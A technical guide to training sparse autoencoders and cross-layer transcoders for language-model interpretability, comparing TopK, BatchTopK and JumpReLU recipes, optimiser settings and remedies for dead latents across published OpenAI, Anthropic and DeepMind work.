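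A TopK autoencoder becomes specialised to its k, so its error gets much worse if a researcher later lets many more latents through. Gao and colleagues fixed this by adding one eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k. The resulting autoencoder is slightly worse at k but works at every value, so one training run can replace several.

BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents per token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) found that some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few were start markers, which contain almost no information. A token's latents also depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with one fixed threshold for all latents, the average over many batches of the smallest value kept. In the table that value is 4. *Persistent Sparse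 Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same approach for all its autoencoders.

Although BatchTopK compares every value in the batch, an autoencoder split over 512 accelerators needs only one shared cut-off to apply it. The accelerators could find this cut-off by testing several candidates and adding up how many latents exceed each, which means exchanging a few counts instead of candidate latents for every token.

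### Train a threshold that has no gradient

JumpReLU's separate thresholds make it harder to train. Its loss charges a fixed amount for every active latent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of latents that are not zero. The charge doesn't depend on a latent's size, so it causes no shrinkage. For an isolated latent with a direction of length 1, leaving out a value of θ adds θ² to the error and saves λ, so the best threshold is √λ. In a real dictionary the latents overlap, and the best thresholds differ.

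Ordinary training can't find these thresholds. Moving one from 4 to 4.01 changes nothing on a given token unless the encoder's output happens to lie between the two, so the gradient is almost always zero. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, however. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the tokens whose encoder output falls inside a narrow window of width ε around the threshold. Each of these tokens contributes

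$$\frac{I - \lambda}{\varepsilon}, \qquad I = 2\theta\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction and I measures how much the latent helps the reconstruction at the threshold. If I is smaller than λ, the latent isn't worth its charge and the threshold rises. If I is larger, the threshold falls.

The window width is another setting to choose. Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide window gives good sparsity but worse reconstruction. With a very narrow window, so few tokens contribute that the thresholds fail to train, and L0 stays high. They settled on a width of 0.001 for activations with an average squared length of 1.

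Even at a reasonable setting, a run can show little progress early on. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that DeepMind's version took about 2 billion tokens to train. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly fell and raising λ seemed to have no effect. DeepMind trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, long enough to get past this stage, but a team that tests its settings on short runs might give up on settings that would have worked.

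In January 2025, Anthropic replaced the method's count of active latents with the sum of tanh(4v), where v is a latent's value times the length of its decoder column. The function reaches 0.96 at v = 0.5 and is almost flat after that, so the sum behaves much like a count. Anthropic also let the approximate gradients reach all the weights, whereas in DeepMind's version the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. Anthropic's window is 2 units wide for activations with an average length of √d. At d = 8,192, that is about 22 times as wide as DeepMind's on the same scale, so many more tokens contribute to each update. According to the LessWrong post, L0 now responds to λ without a long wait. Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so it isn't clear which helps most.

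### Give JumpReLU a target

With a fixed λ, JumpReLU still needs a sweep. To match TopK at k = 16, Bussmann and colleagues had to set λ to 0.004 on GPT-2 small and 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B, a fivefold difference. At k = 64 the values were 0.0008 and 0.001, so no constant factor converts λ from one model to the other.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the fixed charge with a quadratic penalty around a target, L*:

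$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\|z\|_0 - L^*\right)^2$$

The slope of the penalty is 4λ(‖z‖₀ − L*)/L*. With a target of 100, the slope is 2λ for a token with 150 active latents, zero for one with 100, and −2λ for one with 50, so the loss rewards that last token for activating more latents. McDougall and colleagues say that at twice the target, the slope roughly matches that of the ordinary penalty. Their printed formula makes it four times as steep, whereas a factor of 1/(2L*) in the penalty would make the two slopes match. Anyone who reuses a λ from the older loss should check which version their code contains.

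Activating more latents generally improves the reconstruction, so L0 should settle slightly above the target. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried a similar penalty on Gemma 2 9B and got close to their targets, with about the same error at a given L0 as before. McDougall and colleagues could set the target L0 directly to 10, 50, 100 or 150.

As written, the penalty squares each token's distance from the target, so it discourages variation in the number of active features between tokens as well as a wrong average. That variation is one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK. A team can preserve it by squaring the distance between the batch average and the target instead.

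Both JumpReLU and TopK also produce a few latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. But 0.06% is about 79 latents, which would account for at least 8 of the active latents on the average token. McDougall and colleagues eliminated these latents by adding a second penalty on latents that are active very often.

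### What the comparisons show

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three other designs on GPT-2 small, using 32,768 latents. TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same L0, and the gap grew with width. It also beat ProLU, a close relative of JumpReLU that uses a different approximate gradient. It performed about as well as Gated autoencoders, an earlier DeepMind design that determines which latents are active separately from how large they are. When reconstructions replaced GPT-2's activations, those from TopK degraded the model's predictions least. The ReLU baseline alone required a sweep over four learning rates and five values of λ.

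On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind found that their own design, JumpReLU, was as good as TopK or slightly better, and consistently better than Gated. Five people rated 405 latents in total and found those from all three designs about equally interpretable.

BatchTopK had a lower error than TopK on both models that Bussmann and colleagues tested. It also had a lower error than JumpReLU, but on Gemma 2 2B it disrupted the language model's predictions more, except at k = 16. They trained for only a billion tokens, which may have been too few for JumpReLU if the experience in the LessWrong post is typical.

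Each team found its own design at least competitive, and the newer designs perform similarly, so it is reasonable to choose by convenience. BatchTopK is probably the easiest to start with. JumpReLU with a sparsity target suits a very wide dictionary, because each accelerator can apply its thresholds without communicating with the others.

### Which L0 to aim for

Being able to set L0 precisely helps only if the team knows which value to target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 produces wrong latents. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial activations made from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present in each activation. At an L0 of 11, the latents matched the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent also contained positive components of features that tended to occur with its own feature, and negative components of features that tended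 not to.

Training encourages this mixing because it lowers the error. At an L0 of 5, the autoencoder with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Comparing designs by their error at a fixed L0, as all three teams did, could therefore favour the worse dictionary. This is a serious problem with those comparisons, at least at low L0.

An L0 that is too high is easier to correct during training than one that is too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the autoencoder still found the right features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Recipes with a sparsity penalty tend to start with a high L0 anyway, because they raise the penalty coefficient λ gradually from zero. DeepMind raised it over 10,000 steps for the first Gemma Scope and 50,000 for the second, and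 Anthropic's 2025 recipe raises it over the whole run. A team using TopK could get the same protection by starting with a large k and reducing it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 without knowing the features by measuring how similar the decoder directions are to one another, ignoring sign. Latents that mix features have components in common, so the average similarity is lowest near the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way was also the best for detecting known concepts from a few latents. They conclude that most dictionaries in common use have an L0 that is too low.

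The artificial features were few and perpendicular, and a real language model may not have a single correct L0. The method also requires dictionaries at several values of L0, so it still involves a sweep. A narrow sweep before the main run still seems worthwhile, and if the results are ambiguous, the experiments suggest choosing a higher L0.

### Lower the learning rate as the dictionary widens

All three companies used the Adam optimiser. At each update, it changes a weight by

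$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ϵ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the step about as large as η whatever the scale of the gradient.

If the learning rate η is too high, the error stops falling early or the run diverges, while a rate that is too low wastes tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that still converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million lowers it by a factor of 11. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget, so a team has to settle its token budget before choosing the learning rate.

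Both OpenAI and Anthropic swept learning rates on small runs and extrapolated. Templeton and colleagues found that the best rate fell approximately as a power law in compute. For the Sonnet autoencoders, they then tested a narrow range around the predicted value and kept the rate that gave the lowest loss. This check is sensible because OpenAI's fits were noisy, especially on GPT-4.

DeepMind used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ for every dictionary in both Gemma Scope suites. The widths ranged from about 16,000 to a million latents, and OpenAI's rule implies that the upper limit on the learning rate changes eightfold over that range. A single rate can work if it is safe for the widest dictionary and the team accepts slower learning in the narrow ones. This saves a lot of tuning when training hundreds of autoencoders, but it would be risky to assume that the same rate works at 16 million latents.

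### What larger batches change

OpenAI's batches of 131,072 tokens keep accelerators busy and reduce the number of updates. A run of 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 updates at that size, compared with 9.8 million at DeepMind's batch size of 4,096. Above the critical batch size, doubling the batch no longer comes close to halving the number of updates needed, so the error is higher for the same number of tokens. Batch size hardly matters at convergence, but Gao and colleagues found that it made a substantial difference for a fixed compute budget. Anthropic believed that its batches were below the critical size, both at 2,048 to 4,096 tokens in 2024 and at 32,768 in 2025.

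Large batches also make Adam's ϵ matter. The program averages gradients over the batch, so a latent that is active on one token out of 131,072 gets a tiny gradient. In the running example with k = 32, the average latent is active once in every four batches, and the typical gradient of one of its decoder weights is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. This assumes that activations have length 1, the active latents are of similar size, and the error is 30%. With the usual ϵ of 10⁻⁸, updates to that weight would be less than half the intended size. For a latent ten times rarer, they would be about a fifth of the intended size.

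Such a run would look normal because the error would keep falling while rare latents learned too slowly. Gao and colleagues set ϵ to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, which restores about 93% of the step for the average latent in this estimate and 80% for the rarer one. They lowered it further for some of their largest runs as a precaution. DeepMind kept 10⁻⁸, which is much less of a problem with small batches and narrower dictionaries.

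### Clip the gradients and average the weights

A few unusually large gradients can destabilise training, so gradient clipping scales the whole gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a set value. Gao and colleagues needed clipping for autoencoders trained on GPT-4, where runs at higher learning rates otherwise became unstable and diverged, but not for those trained on GPT-2 small. Anthropic clips at a norm of 1. In 2024 it suspected that its initial weights were part of the problem, because the initial error rose with width, and hoped that better ones might make clipping unnecessary, but it was still clipping in 2025.

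OpenAI updated its moving average of the weights at each step by combining 99.9% of the old average with 0.1% of the current weights. The average covers roughly the last thousand updates and smooths out the jitter that a high learning rate causes. It allowed slightly higher learning rates and made training a little less sensitive to the exact rate. Early in a run, the average is worse than the current weights because it still includes much older weights. OpenAI therefore reported whichever version had the lower error for runs that stopped before convergence.

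| Setting | OpenAI (2024) | Anthropic (2025) | DeepMind (2024, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 131,072 | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | Falls with width | From scaling laws, 2 × 10⁻⁴ by default | 7 × 10⁻⁵ throughout |
| Schedule | Constant | Falls to zero over the last 20% | Rises over the first 1,000 steps |
| Weight of past gradients in m | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

### What carries over from language models

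Adam, gradient clipping and extrapolating from small runs all come from ordinary language-model training. Language-model developers also usually lower the learning rate during training, but this practice transfers less well. OpenAI tried several schedules for sparse autoencoders and found no consistent saving in tokens. Lower rates did seem to leave fewer dead latents, which may be a better reason to use them.

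Most language-model developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Anthropic does not use it for autoencoders, and Stevens says that practically nobody does, probably because a rare latent would lose strength between the tokens that activate it. Many teams instead rescale each decoder column to length 1 after every update and remove the part of the gradient that would only change its length. Training with an L1 penalty requires either this rescaling or a corrected penalty. The rescaling is optional with TopK, though Gao and colleagues found that it slightly lowered the error.

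DeepMind also turned off momentum, Adam's averaging of past gradients in m, after finding that this slightly improved results for JumpReLU. The quality gain is too small to matter much, but training without momentum also removes the need to store m, which would free 1.1 TB of memory in the running example.

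## Prevent and revive dead latents

A dead latent is one that is never active. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI call a latent dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens.

A latent gets no gradient from the loss on tokens where its activation is zero. A healthy latent gets a gradient again at the next token that activates it, but no token activates a dead latent, so its own weights don't change. It can revive only if something else changes, such as the offset $b_{pre}$ that all latents share.

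A dead latent uses as much memory as a live one. In the running example, each latent has 16,384 weights, which take up 262 KB with their gradients and Adam state. Dead latents also waste compute, even with sparse kernels, because the encoder's forward pass still includes every latent.

The cut-off of 10 million tokens is short for rare concepts. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would look dead about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues note that their method limits how rarely a latent can activate to roughly one token in 10 million, because it starts retraining any latent that is inactive for longer. A team looking for very rare concepts may want a longer cut-off.

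### How the problem grew with width

| Run | Width | Dead | Live latents | Latents paid for per live one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.02 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small, no remedies | 2 million | up to 90% | 0.2 million | 10 |
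| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 7% | 15.6 million | 1.08 |

In the Sonnet runs of Templeton and colleagues, the final increase in width made the dictionary eight times wider but produced only 4.3 times as many live latents. OpenAI's GPT-4 run ended with more live latents in a dictionary half as wide. The two companies used different language models, sparsity rules and amounts of data, so the difference can't be attributed to any one remedy. OpenAI's GPT-2 runs show that many latents can die even when the language model is small.

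### How the L1 penalty kills latents

At the start of training, a latent's direction is random, so activating it seldom reduces the error by more than the L1 penalty it adds. Each time the latent is active, the gradient pushes its value down, until it is hardly ever active. In February 2024, Anthropic described this as the L1 penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction".

In very wide autoencoders trained in 2023, most latents were active extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. The encoder rows of these latents were almost parallel, while their decoder columns looked random. Anthropic traced the shared encoder direction to a few neurons in the language model that are weakly active on all text. These neurons provide a nearly constant input, so putting weight on them works like an extra negative bias. The random-looking decoder columns are consistent with these latents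 never having learned anything useful.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

The earliest of Anthropic's remedies gave dead latents new weights, a method that Anthropic called neuron resampling. On the one-layer model of 2023, the program did this four times during training:

1. It found the latents that had not been active in the last 12,500 updates, or about 100 million tokens.
2. It measured the loss on 819,200 activations and picked one for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss.
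3. It pointed the latent's decoder column and encoder row at the chosen activation, with an encoder row only a fifth as long as the average for live latents.
4. It set the latent's encoder bias to zero and reset Adam's running averages for the new weights.

Squaring the loss favours activations that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so one with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to get a latent. The short encoder row makes the new latent weak at first, which limits the disruption to the others. Even so, the loss jumped at each resampling, and training diverged if the program resampled too often. In very large autoencoders, more than half the latents could still end up dead.

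In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a replacement. At each step, the program runs the autoencoder a second time with only the latents that have been inactive for 2 million tokens. It replaces their ReLU with an exponential, which always has a positive slope, so even a latent with a very negative encoder output gets a gradient. It then scales the combined output of these latents to half the length of the error left by the live latents, and adds a loss for the difference between the scaled output and that error. Because the scaled output is always shorter than the error, the gradient tends to raise the dead latents' values until they are active again.

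Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute. The same compute could train an ordinary autoencoder twice as wide, so ghost gradients are worthwhile only if more than half of the wider autoencoder's latents would be dead. Anthropic thought this was often the case for very large autoencoders.

Ghost gradients left few dead latents in Anthropic's tests, and often none. In February, Anthropic reported a bug that had applied them to every latent early in training, and fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The method had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones. By March, Anthropic had made enough other changes to its training that it no longer saw a meaningful benefit.

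### Give latents a better start

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used neither method, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The team hadn't tested every change separately, but two of the changes directly address the cause of dead latents.

One way to prevent dead latents is to warm up the sparsity penalty. Its coefficient λ rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to learn useful directions before their activations are heavily penalized.

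The other is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Suppose that a latent has an encoder row w of length 1, and that its value p = w · x is positive. If its decoder column is also w, adding the latent to an empty reconstruction changes the squared error from $\|x\|^2$ to

$$\|x - p\,w\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - p^2$$

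If the decoder column is instead an unrelated direction u of length 1, the error becomes

$$\|x - p\,u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2p\,(u \cdot x) + p^2$$

The middle term averages to zero over random directions, so the error rises by p² on average. With x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), for example, the matching column lowers the error from 25 to 16, while a random column raises it to 34 on average. A latent initialized with the matching column therefore lowers the error the first time it is active, whereas one with a random column usually raises it, and the gradient pushes its activation towards zero. The two weight matrices can diverge after the first step.

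Anthropic reported that this recipe worked without problems at widths up to single-digit millions, on language models of various sizes. A month later, Templeton and colleagues followed the same general recipe on Sonnet and reported 35% dead latents at a width of 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Sonnet's activations or the length of the runs may explain the difference. A low share of dead latents on small models is therefore weak evidence that a wide run on a large model will go well.

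### The auxiliary loss

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues added a second loss that trains dead latents to predict whatever error the live ones leave. They call it AuxK and describe it as similar to ghost gradients. With e for the leftover error, the full loss is

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z_{dead}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

where $z_{dead}$ contains the 512 dead latents with the largest encoder outputs on that token, and zeros elsewhere.

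Suppose a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 receives the input (5, 4). TopK keeps only latent 1, which has the direction (1, 0) and the value 5, leaving an error of (0, 4). A dead latent with the direction (−0.6, 0.8) has an encoder output of 0.2. The auxiliary loss turns its decoder column towards (0, 1), the direction of the error, and makes its encoder row respond more strongly to this input. Once the latent has the largest value on another token, it is alive again and learns from the main loss.

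Gao and colleagues choose a power of two close to half of d, so the number is 512 for GPT-2 small and would be 4,096 for the running example. They found that training was not very sensitive to this number or to the weight of 1/32.

The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to computation because the encoder has already computed the dead latents' outputs, and the rest involves only a few hundred latents per token. In the running example, the extra matrix products for 512 latents would add about 0.01% to the arithmetic of sparse training. Searching the pre-activations for the best dead latents probably takes longer. On a large cluster, the accelerators also have to add up a second set of partial reconstructions. By the earlier estimate, this would add 86 milliseconds to a step of about 270 milliseconds, so the slowdown could exceed 10% unless the summation overlaps with other work.

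At large scale, the auxiliary loss was on rare occasions NaN ("not a number"), the result a computer gives for invalid operations such as zero divided by zero. This may happen because OpenAI's program divides the loss by the size of the leftover error on each token, which could be zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one can spread through the gradients to all the weights and ruin the run. Gao and colleagues replace the auxiliary loss with zero whenever it is NaN, and losing it for one step does no harm.

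To see which changes mattered, OpenAI trained autoencoders with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, with k = 32. It attributes most of the reduction in dead latents to the combination of the auxiliary loss and the transposed start. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell for the rest of training. OpenAI's 16-million-latent run stopped before convergence, so its 7% share of dead latents might have fallen further. In a separate test with 131,072 latents, the transposed start also substantially lowered reconstruction error.

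Older remedies also worked for OpenAI. It trained ReLU, ProLU and Gated autoencoders for comparison, resampling their dead latents four times on GPT-2 small and warming up the sparsity penalty instead on GPT-4. These autoencoders generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones.

### Start with too many active latents

By January 2025, Anthropic had moved to JumpReLU and added two other protections. The first sets each latent's encoder bias before training so that the latent is active on a fraction 10,000/n of tokens. About 10,000 latents are therefore active on every token, whatever the width. At the running example's width, each latent would start active on one token in 1,700, or about 6,000 times in 10 million tokens. The second raises the sparsity penalty over the whole run, which gradually reduces the number of active latents per token.

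The second protection is a small penalty on inactive latents, which Anthropic found extremely helpful. It has the form

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|d_i\|$$

where $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold, $f_i$ its value and $\|d_i\|$ the length of its decoder column. The constant $\lambda_P$ is only 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 20 for the sparsity penalty. It has to be tiny because a typical latent is inactive on almost every token, so even a very weak push adds up.

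In the printed formula, $f_i$ is the value after the threshold, which is zero for every inactive latent. With that definition, the penalty would lower thresholds and shorten decoder columns, but would never raise an encoder output. Anthropic's name for the penalty, "pre-act loss", suggests that $f_i$ should be the value before the threshold, so anyone implementing it should check which is meant. Anthropic did not report what share of latents died with this recipe, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

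### Latents that are dead before training starts

Some latents never get a chance to learn. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to dimensions that have a large and nearly constant value on every token. (The massive activations that inflate reconstruction scores, by contrast, occur on only a few tokens.)

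If μ is the average activation, a latent with encoder row w has the output

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

before any biases. The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose that one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large dimension adds 10 to the output on every token, so the latent is always active. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the latent is never active.

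Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows, the share of latents whose output is negative on all of 100,000 tokens is approximately

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives almost nothing at γ = 1, 8% at γ = 3 and 39% at γ = 15, and can never exceed 50%. TopK is harsher, because a latent also has to be among the k largest on some token. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the corresponding formula gives 84% at γ = 3, and the limit is 99.2%.

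They checked these predictions on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for those that never made the top k. After training with identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The dead share can vary as much between layers of the same model. On the protein model ESM3, it fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

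Training can revive some dead latents. In experiments on artificial activations with γ = 20, latents outcompeted by larger ones revived within about 200,000 steps, as the larger ones shrank. Latents whose outputs were always negative could revive only after $b_{pre}$ learned the average activation. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The auxiliary loss does little for latents that start out negative, because it applies a ReLU first and so gives them no gradient.

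The remedy is to start $b_{pre}$ at the centre of the activations, which adds no computation during training. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median as the centre. Before any training, 83% of latents were dead on ESM3 without centring and almost none with it. On AlphaFold3, centring lowered the share from 98% to less than 5%. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents for ESM3 captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. Centring failed on one model, Evo1, which was trained on genomes. Four directions hold 99% of the variance in its activations, so latents that point elsewhere can't reach the top k. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction fixed this.

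OpenAI already started $b_{pre}$ at the geometric median. Anthropic did so in 2023 but started its biases at zero in the April 2024 recipe, so an off-centre average could have killed some of Sonnet's latents. This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula for ReLU autoencoders doesn't depend on width and never exceeds 50%, while Anthropic's share of dead latents at the same layer rose from 2% to 65% as the dictionary widened. Simon and colleagues could also train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. Centring is still worth doing because it takes so little compute, but other causes probably account for most dead latents in language-model dictionaries with millions of latents.

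### Tie each encoder row to its decoder column

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, maintain part of the transposed initialization throughout training. They define a latent's alignment score as the dot product of its encoder row and decoder column. In the trained autoencoders they examined, the scores clustered near 1 and near 0. They conjecture that the latents in the cluster near 0 are meaningless artefacts of training.

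Their method holds every score at exactly 1. Instead of learning the encoder row directly, the program learns a free vector a and adds enough of the decoder column d to meet the condition:

$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

If d = (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder row is a = (1, 0), then a · d = 0.6, so the program adds 0.4d to a. The encoder row becomes (1.24, 0.32), and its dot product with d is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1.

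With 4,096 latents, standard ReLU autoencoders had about 20% dead latents, and aligned ones had almost none. The aligned autoencoders also had better reconstruction, and separate runs learned more similar directions. These benefits extended to TopK and BatchTopK, to dictionaries of 65,000 latents and to runs of 500 million tokens. Keeping the encoder equal to the transposed decoder throughout training also prevented dead latents, but it made reconstruction worse.

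Under the constraint, the encoder bias can still become so negative that a latent is never active, so Brzozowski and Chung's claim that the constraint removes dead latents structurally is a little strong. Their argument for a score of 1 also comes from a case with one latent and no bias. The toy autoencoder from the beginning has scores of 5, because its encoder needs large outputs and a large negative bias to remove false signals, and no aligned autoencoder could reproduce its solution exactly. False signals are smaller in thousands of dimensions, so this may matter little there, as the improved reconstruction suggests.

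The method would be easy to add to a very large run. OpenAI's sharding keeps each latent's encoder row and decoder column on the same accelerator, so the method needs no extra communication. But it is unknown whether it still prevents dead latents in an autoencoder with 16 million latents.

### Which remedies have worked at scale

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Dead latents were not a problem in L1 autoencoders as long as the L1 penalty was warmed up. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, never had any dead latents, possibly because they have no separate encoder or bias that could drift away from the decoder.

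BatchTopK had dead latents at the lowest L0 tested, 15, despite the auxiliary loss. The problem was worse for a Matryoshka version, in which the first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. Most of these latents activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as live. Each artificial activation contained 34 features on average, so the dead latents may be another effect of setting L0 too low.

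| Remedy | Largest width reported | Dead latents at that width |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty warm-up and transposed start | 34 million | 65% |
| Auxiliary loss, transposed start and centring | 16.8 million | 7% |
| Aligned Training | 65,000 | Near zero |
| Centring, tested separately | 8,192 | Near zero on most models |
| Matching Pursuit | 4,096 | None |

OpenAI's combination is the only one in the table with a low share of dead latents above 10 million latents, so it is the safest choice for a very wide run. The newer methods may be better, but they would have to work at several hundred times the width their inventors tested. A pilot with a million or more latents on the subject model would be a much better test than a small dictionary.

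### A live latent can still be useless

Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction in *SynthSAEBench* and no dead latents, but its latents matched the known features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved but its latents matched the features even less well. Matching Pursuit was using accidental overlaps between features to lower the error.

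Reviving latents doesn't always help on real activations either. On ESM3, rescaling each activation separately reduced the dead share from about 75% to 20%, but the dictionary captured fewer biological concepts. The auxiliary loss carries a similar risk, since it trains latents on the remaining error, including any noise.

A histogram of how often each latent is active is more informative than the share of dead latents alone. In Anthropic's 2023 autoencoders, the rarely active latents formed a separate hump, and many of them could be counted as live if the sample was large enough. Gao and colleagues found only one hump in their histograms, which is reassuring, though a latent can be active at a normal rate and still have no clear meaning.

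## Train one dictionary across many layers

An autoencoder for one layer shows which latents are active there, but not how earlier layers produced them or how later layers use them. Tracing a computation from the prompt to the answer requires latents at every layer and a way to connect them. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were training dictionaries that each cover many layers, which requires far more decoder weights.

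### Why separate dictionaries are hard to connect

Many features stay in the residual stream for several layers, and a separate autoencoder at each layer learns its own copy of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model combines two features into a third over a few layers. Separate autoencoders would need 13 latents to describe this, and most of the links between latents would only connect a latent to its own copy at the next layer. A shared dictionary could describe it with three latents.

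A model may also compute one feature in several layers at once, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. A layer can often compute part of its output without using what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Two neighbouring layers then behave almost like one layer with twice as many neurons, and a dictionary trained on either layer's output alone finds only part of the feature.

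The MLP neurons between two dictionaries cause a different problem. A latent in one autoencoder usually affects a latent in the next through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect depends on what else is active. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour) then become too large to study, or mix what happens on one input with what happens in general.

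### Transcoders, crosscoders and their combination

A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. When transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention patterns are held fixed, each latent has a linear effect on the encoder outputs of later latents, equal to its value times a weight. The latents may be less novel than they look, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many are effectively single neurons.

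A crosscoder has one set of latents for several layers. In the basic version, each latent has an encoder row and a decoder column for every layer, and the encoder sums the results of applying those rows across layers. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent takes input from one layer and reconstructs that layer and the later ones, so a layer's reconstruction can't use information that the model computes only in later layers.

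A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, combines the two ideas. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ contains the values of that layer's latents, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the MLP's output. The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ carries the latents of layer ℓ' to the output of layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

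### Count the decoders

In a three-layer model, layer 1's latents write to three layers, layer 2's to two, and layer 3's to one, so the CLT has 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 decoder matrices. A CLT for a model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so its CLT needs 351 decoder matrices, while separate transcoders would need 26.

The table assumes 2 million latents in total, or about 77,000 per layer, and a billion training tokens. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions.

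| | 26 separate transcoders | One CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrices | 26 | 26 |
| Decoder matrices | 26 | 351 |
| Parameters | 9.2 billion | 67 billion |
| Weights, gradients and Adam state | 147 GB | 1.07 TB |
| Operations, dense training | 5.5 × 10^19 | 4.0 × 10^20 |

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT of this size takes 3.8 × 10^20 operations, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 accelerator running at half its peak speed. For a CLT on Gemma 2 9B with 5 million latents, trained on 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10^21 operations and 3,844 hours. At $2.50 an hour, the two runs would cost about $525 and $9,600. Many academic groups could afford that, although each layer gets far fewer latents than in the widest single-layer dictionaries.

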